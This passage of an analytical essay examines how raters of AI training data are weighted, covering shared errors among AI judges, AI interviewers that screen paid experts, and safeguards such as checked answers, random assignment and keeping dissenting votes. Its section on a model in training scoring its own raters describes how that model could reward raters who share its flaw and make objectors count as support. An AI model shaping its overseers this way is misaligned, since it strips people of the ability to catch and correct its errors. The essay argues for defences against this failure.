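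Much of the recent evidence on shared errors comes from AI judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models shared so many errors that Dawid-Skene did no better overall than a simple majority vote. People's errors may overlap less, but raters who follow the same instructions and consult the same websites will share some.

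### When the AI scores its own raters

A developer could save money by having the AI in training also score its raters. If the AI doesn't recognise the invented limit as a flaw, it will rate all its answers as sound. The seven raters who approve them will then agree with it every time and the three will agree 80% of the time, so the raters get the same weights as under majority scoring.

The danger is greater than with majority scoring, because the AI can favour people who share its mistake even when they are a small minority. Suppose nine raters see the flaw and one misses it. A majority vote would catch the problem, but the AI gives its highest score to the one who missed it. Each round of training may also make the flaw more common, which lowers the scores of everyone who objects to it:

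| Answers with the flaw | Objectors' agreement with the AI | Weight of objectors, if three of ten object | Weight of objectors, if nine of ten object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
| 30% | 70% | 7% | 62% |
| 40% | 60% | 4% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When 40% of answers have the flaw, one mistaken rater outweighs nine correct ones. When more than 50% do, the objectors' weights become negative, so their complaints would count as evidence that the answers were sound.

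So far this loop is only an argument. Nobody seems to have published a case of a model in training that scored its own raters and drifted in this way, or a simulation of the whole cycle. Experiments support some parts of the argument, such as the claim that AI models share errors. *WISE* (2025), which uses Dawid-Skene to combine the answers of AI agents, acknowledges that the method increases the influence of agents that consistently agree with the majority.

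Human raters may also become more approving without being rewarded for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people to judge answers from a version of GPT-4 and told them that it was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, after researching them online. A system that favours approving raters would therefore have many to promote whose approval is sincere.

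Raters who know about the scores have another reason to approve. Volunteers on Community Notes may have conformed to keep their scores high enough to write notes, and a paid rater with a low score could lose work.

### What a rater is for

The argument for giving the three raters 59% of the weight assumes that they are answering a factual question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may judge on the designers' behalf, as the designers would if they had time. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict counts because of whom they represent, much as a legislature's vote does.

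Each role justifies different weights for the same ten people:

| Raters' role | Whom to choose | What to do with a seven-to-three split |
|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the designers | People who judge as the designers would | Side with whichever group the designers agree with |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Weight by accuracy, so the three can win |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Record that 70% approve and 30% don't |
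| Authority | A random, representative group | Probably one vote each, so the seven win |

Coyne suggests that a company may reasonably decide a chatbot's tone for itself, that a question about a drug dose calls for factual evidence, and that what counts as offensive depends on a community's standards. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. Using a single set of weights for every question would therefore be a mistake, even if we knew exactly how accurate each person was.

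Developers have given raters different roles, sometimes within one project. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for hiring raters. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating the raters as evidence. Coyne also warns that a company can advertise its raters as independent while removing those who disagree with it, so that it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour but keeps control.

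Coyne says that agreement among raters is a suitable check when they provide evidence about facts. The ten-rater example suggests that Coyne overrates this check, since the raters who agree most may share a mistake.

The technical methods also rest on contested assumptions. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same things and differ only in how well they judge. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. Both assumptions suit a question about drug doses much better than a political one.

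### AI interviewers for paid experts

Companies that supply AI developers with specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers decide who can become a rater. Rejecting an applicant has the same effect as giving all the judgments they would have made a weight of zero. At least two of these companies use AI to help them decide.

Mercor, one such company, describes the process in its guide *ai interview*. An AI interviewer asks questions about the role, usually for about 20 minutes, then produces a transcript and evaluates the applicant. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how often they did. Mercor calls the AI interview its "standard and only method for screening candidates", though people sometimes interview applicants later. Mercor's job advertisement *Expert Interviewer* offered interviewers $50 to $60 an hour to question shortlisted engineers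 for a leading AI laboratory, using a set of criteria.

According to micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts*, the company's AI interviewer spends five to seven minutes on each of three to five skills. Applicants then do a sample rating task that software scores, while other software checks for cheating. The AI writes a report for human recruiters. In *Hire deeply vetted subject-matter experts to train AI models with human data*, micro1 advertises that it receives more than 100,000 applications a month and offers the "Top 1%" of annotators.

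It would be hard to interview that many people any other way, and asking everyone questions about their field is probably fairer than relying on CVs. The sample task is also closer to a track record than an interview is. But neither company says in these accounts how well its scores predict the accuracy of people's later ratings. Each could measure this by giving some of the people it hires items with known answers. A spoken interview may also reward fluency. Mercor advises applicants to avoid long pauses because the AI may interrupt them, and Marta might do worse at this than Viktor.

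Mercor says it doesn't use interview data to train AI models. Another theoretical risk arises if the interviewing model resembles the model that the experts will later check. Both may then have the same mistaken beliefs, and the interviewer could mark down applicants who would have corrected them.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct protection is to mix in items with independently checked answers. Suppose a specialist checks some of the water-treatment answers, and a fifth of those have the invented limit. With the adjusted weights that Berend and Kontorovich derived for short records, ten checked answers would give the three careful raters 48% of the weight, and twenty would give them 52%, so twenty are just enough in this example. At half an hour each, those twenty checks would take the specialist ten hours, and the same answers can test all ten raters.

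Very small samples can miss the problem. Five answers chosen at random have a 33% chance of including none with the invented limit, in which case all ten raters look perfect. The operator also has to replace the checked answers regularly, since raters may learn to recognise them. The person who writes the answer key must check facts. If designers write down their own opinions instead, the raters who agree with them will score well.

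Checking raters by repeating an item is easier, because nobody has to know the right answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a set of harmfulness ratings for various requests, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters had judged requests about 13 points more harmful on average. But consistent raters can still be wrong, as the seven who miss the invented limit are every time. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing less consistent raters produces better models.

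Random assignment stops a scoring system from sending all the work to people whose judgments match its own. Suppose three of the ten raters, chosen at random, judge each answer, and a specialist reviews any answer on which they disagree. For 70% of the flawed answers, the three will disagree because they include both careful and careless raters. If 200 of 1,000 answers were flawed, 140 of those would reach the specialist, compared with none if the system always chose its three highest scorers under majority scoring. Using five raters per answer would raise that to 183 but would require 2,000 more ratings. Real raters also make mistakes that others don't share, so the specialist would see many sound answers as well.

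Choosing raters entirely at random underuses good judges, as the results with simulated teachers showed. A developer who has reliable scores for raters could send most items to the best ones and a fixed share to randomly chosen ones. The random share would add to the records of raters who are otherwise overlooked, as occasional random consultation does for advisers.

These split verdicts are useful only if the developer keeps the dissenting votes. A data set that stores only the majority's verdict labels the invented limit as sound and leaves out the three objections. Keeping every vote, with a code for who cast it, takes little storage but raises privacy concerns, and some published collections omit the codes. For a factual question, training on a 70–30 split would still reward the mistake, so it is better to hold contested items back until somebody has checked them. Deleting them, as Huang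 and colleagues do with probable ties, makes the data cleaner but may discard cases in which a minority knew something the majority did not.

If every rater misses a flaw, nobody dissents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 items in one collection. To catch such cases, somebody also has to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 2% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict, so this check probably takes the most work for each error it finds.

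Finally, developers can keep the model under review from scoring the raters. Using a different AI as the scorer is cheap but only partly independent, since the models that took the Colombian law test often chose the same wrong answer. Scoring raters against laboratory tests or official documents is better where these exist.

Developers can also change what raters see before they judge. In the other study by Recchia and colleagues, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. They were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. The method may still be worthwhile when people are checking an AI for mistakes, because they most need to catch its wrong answers.
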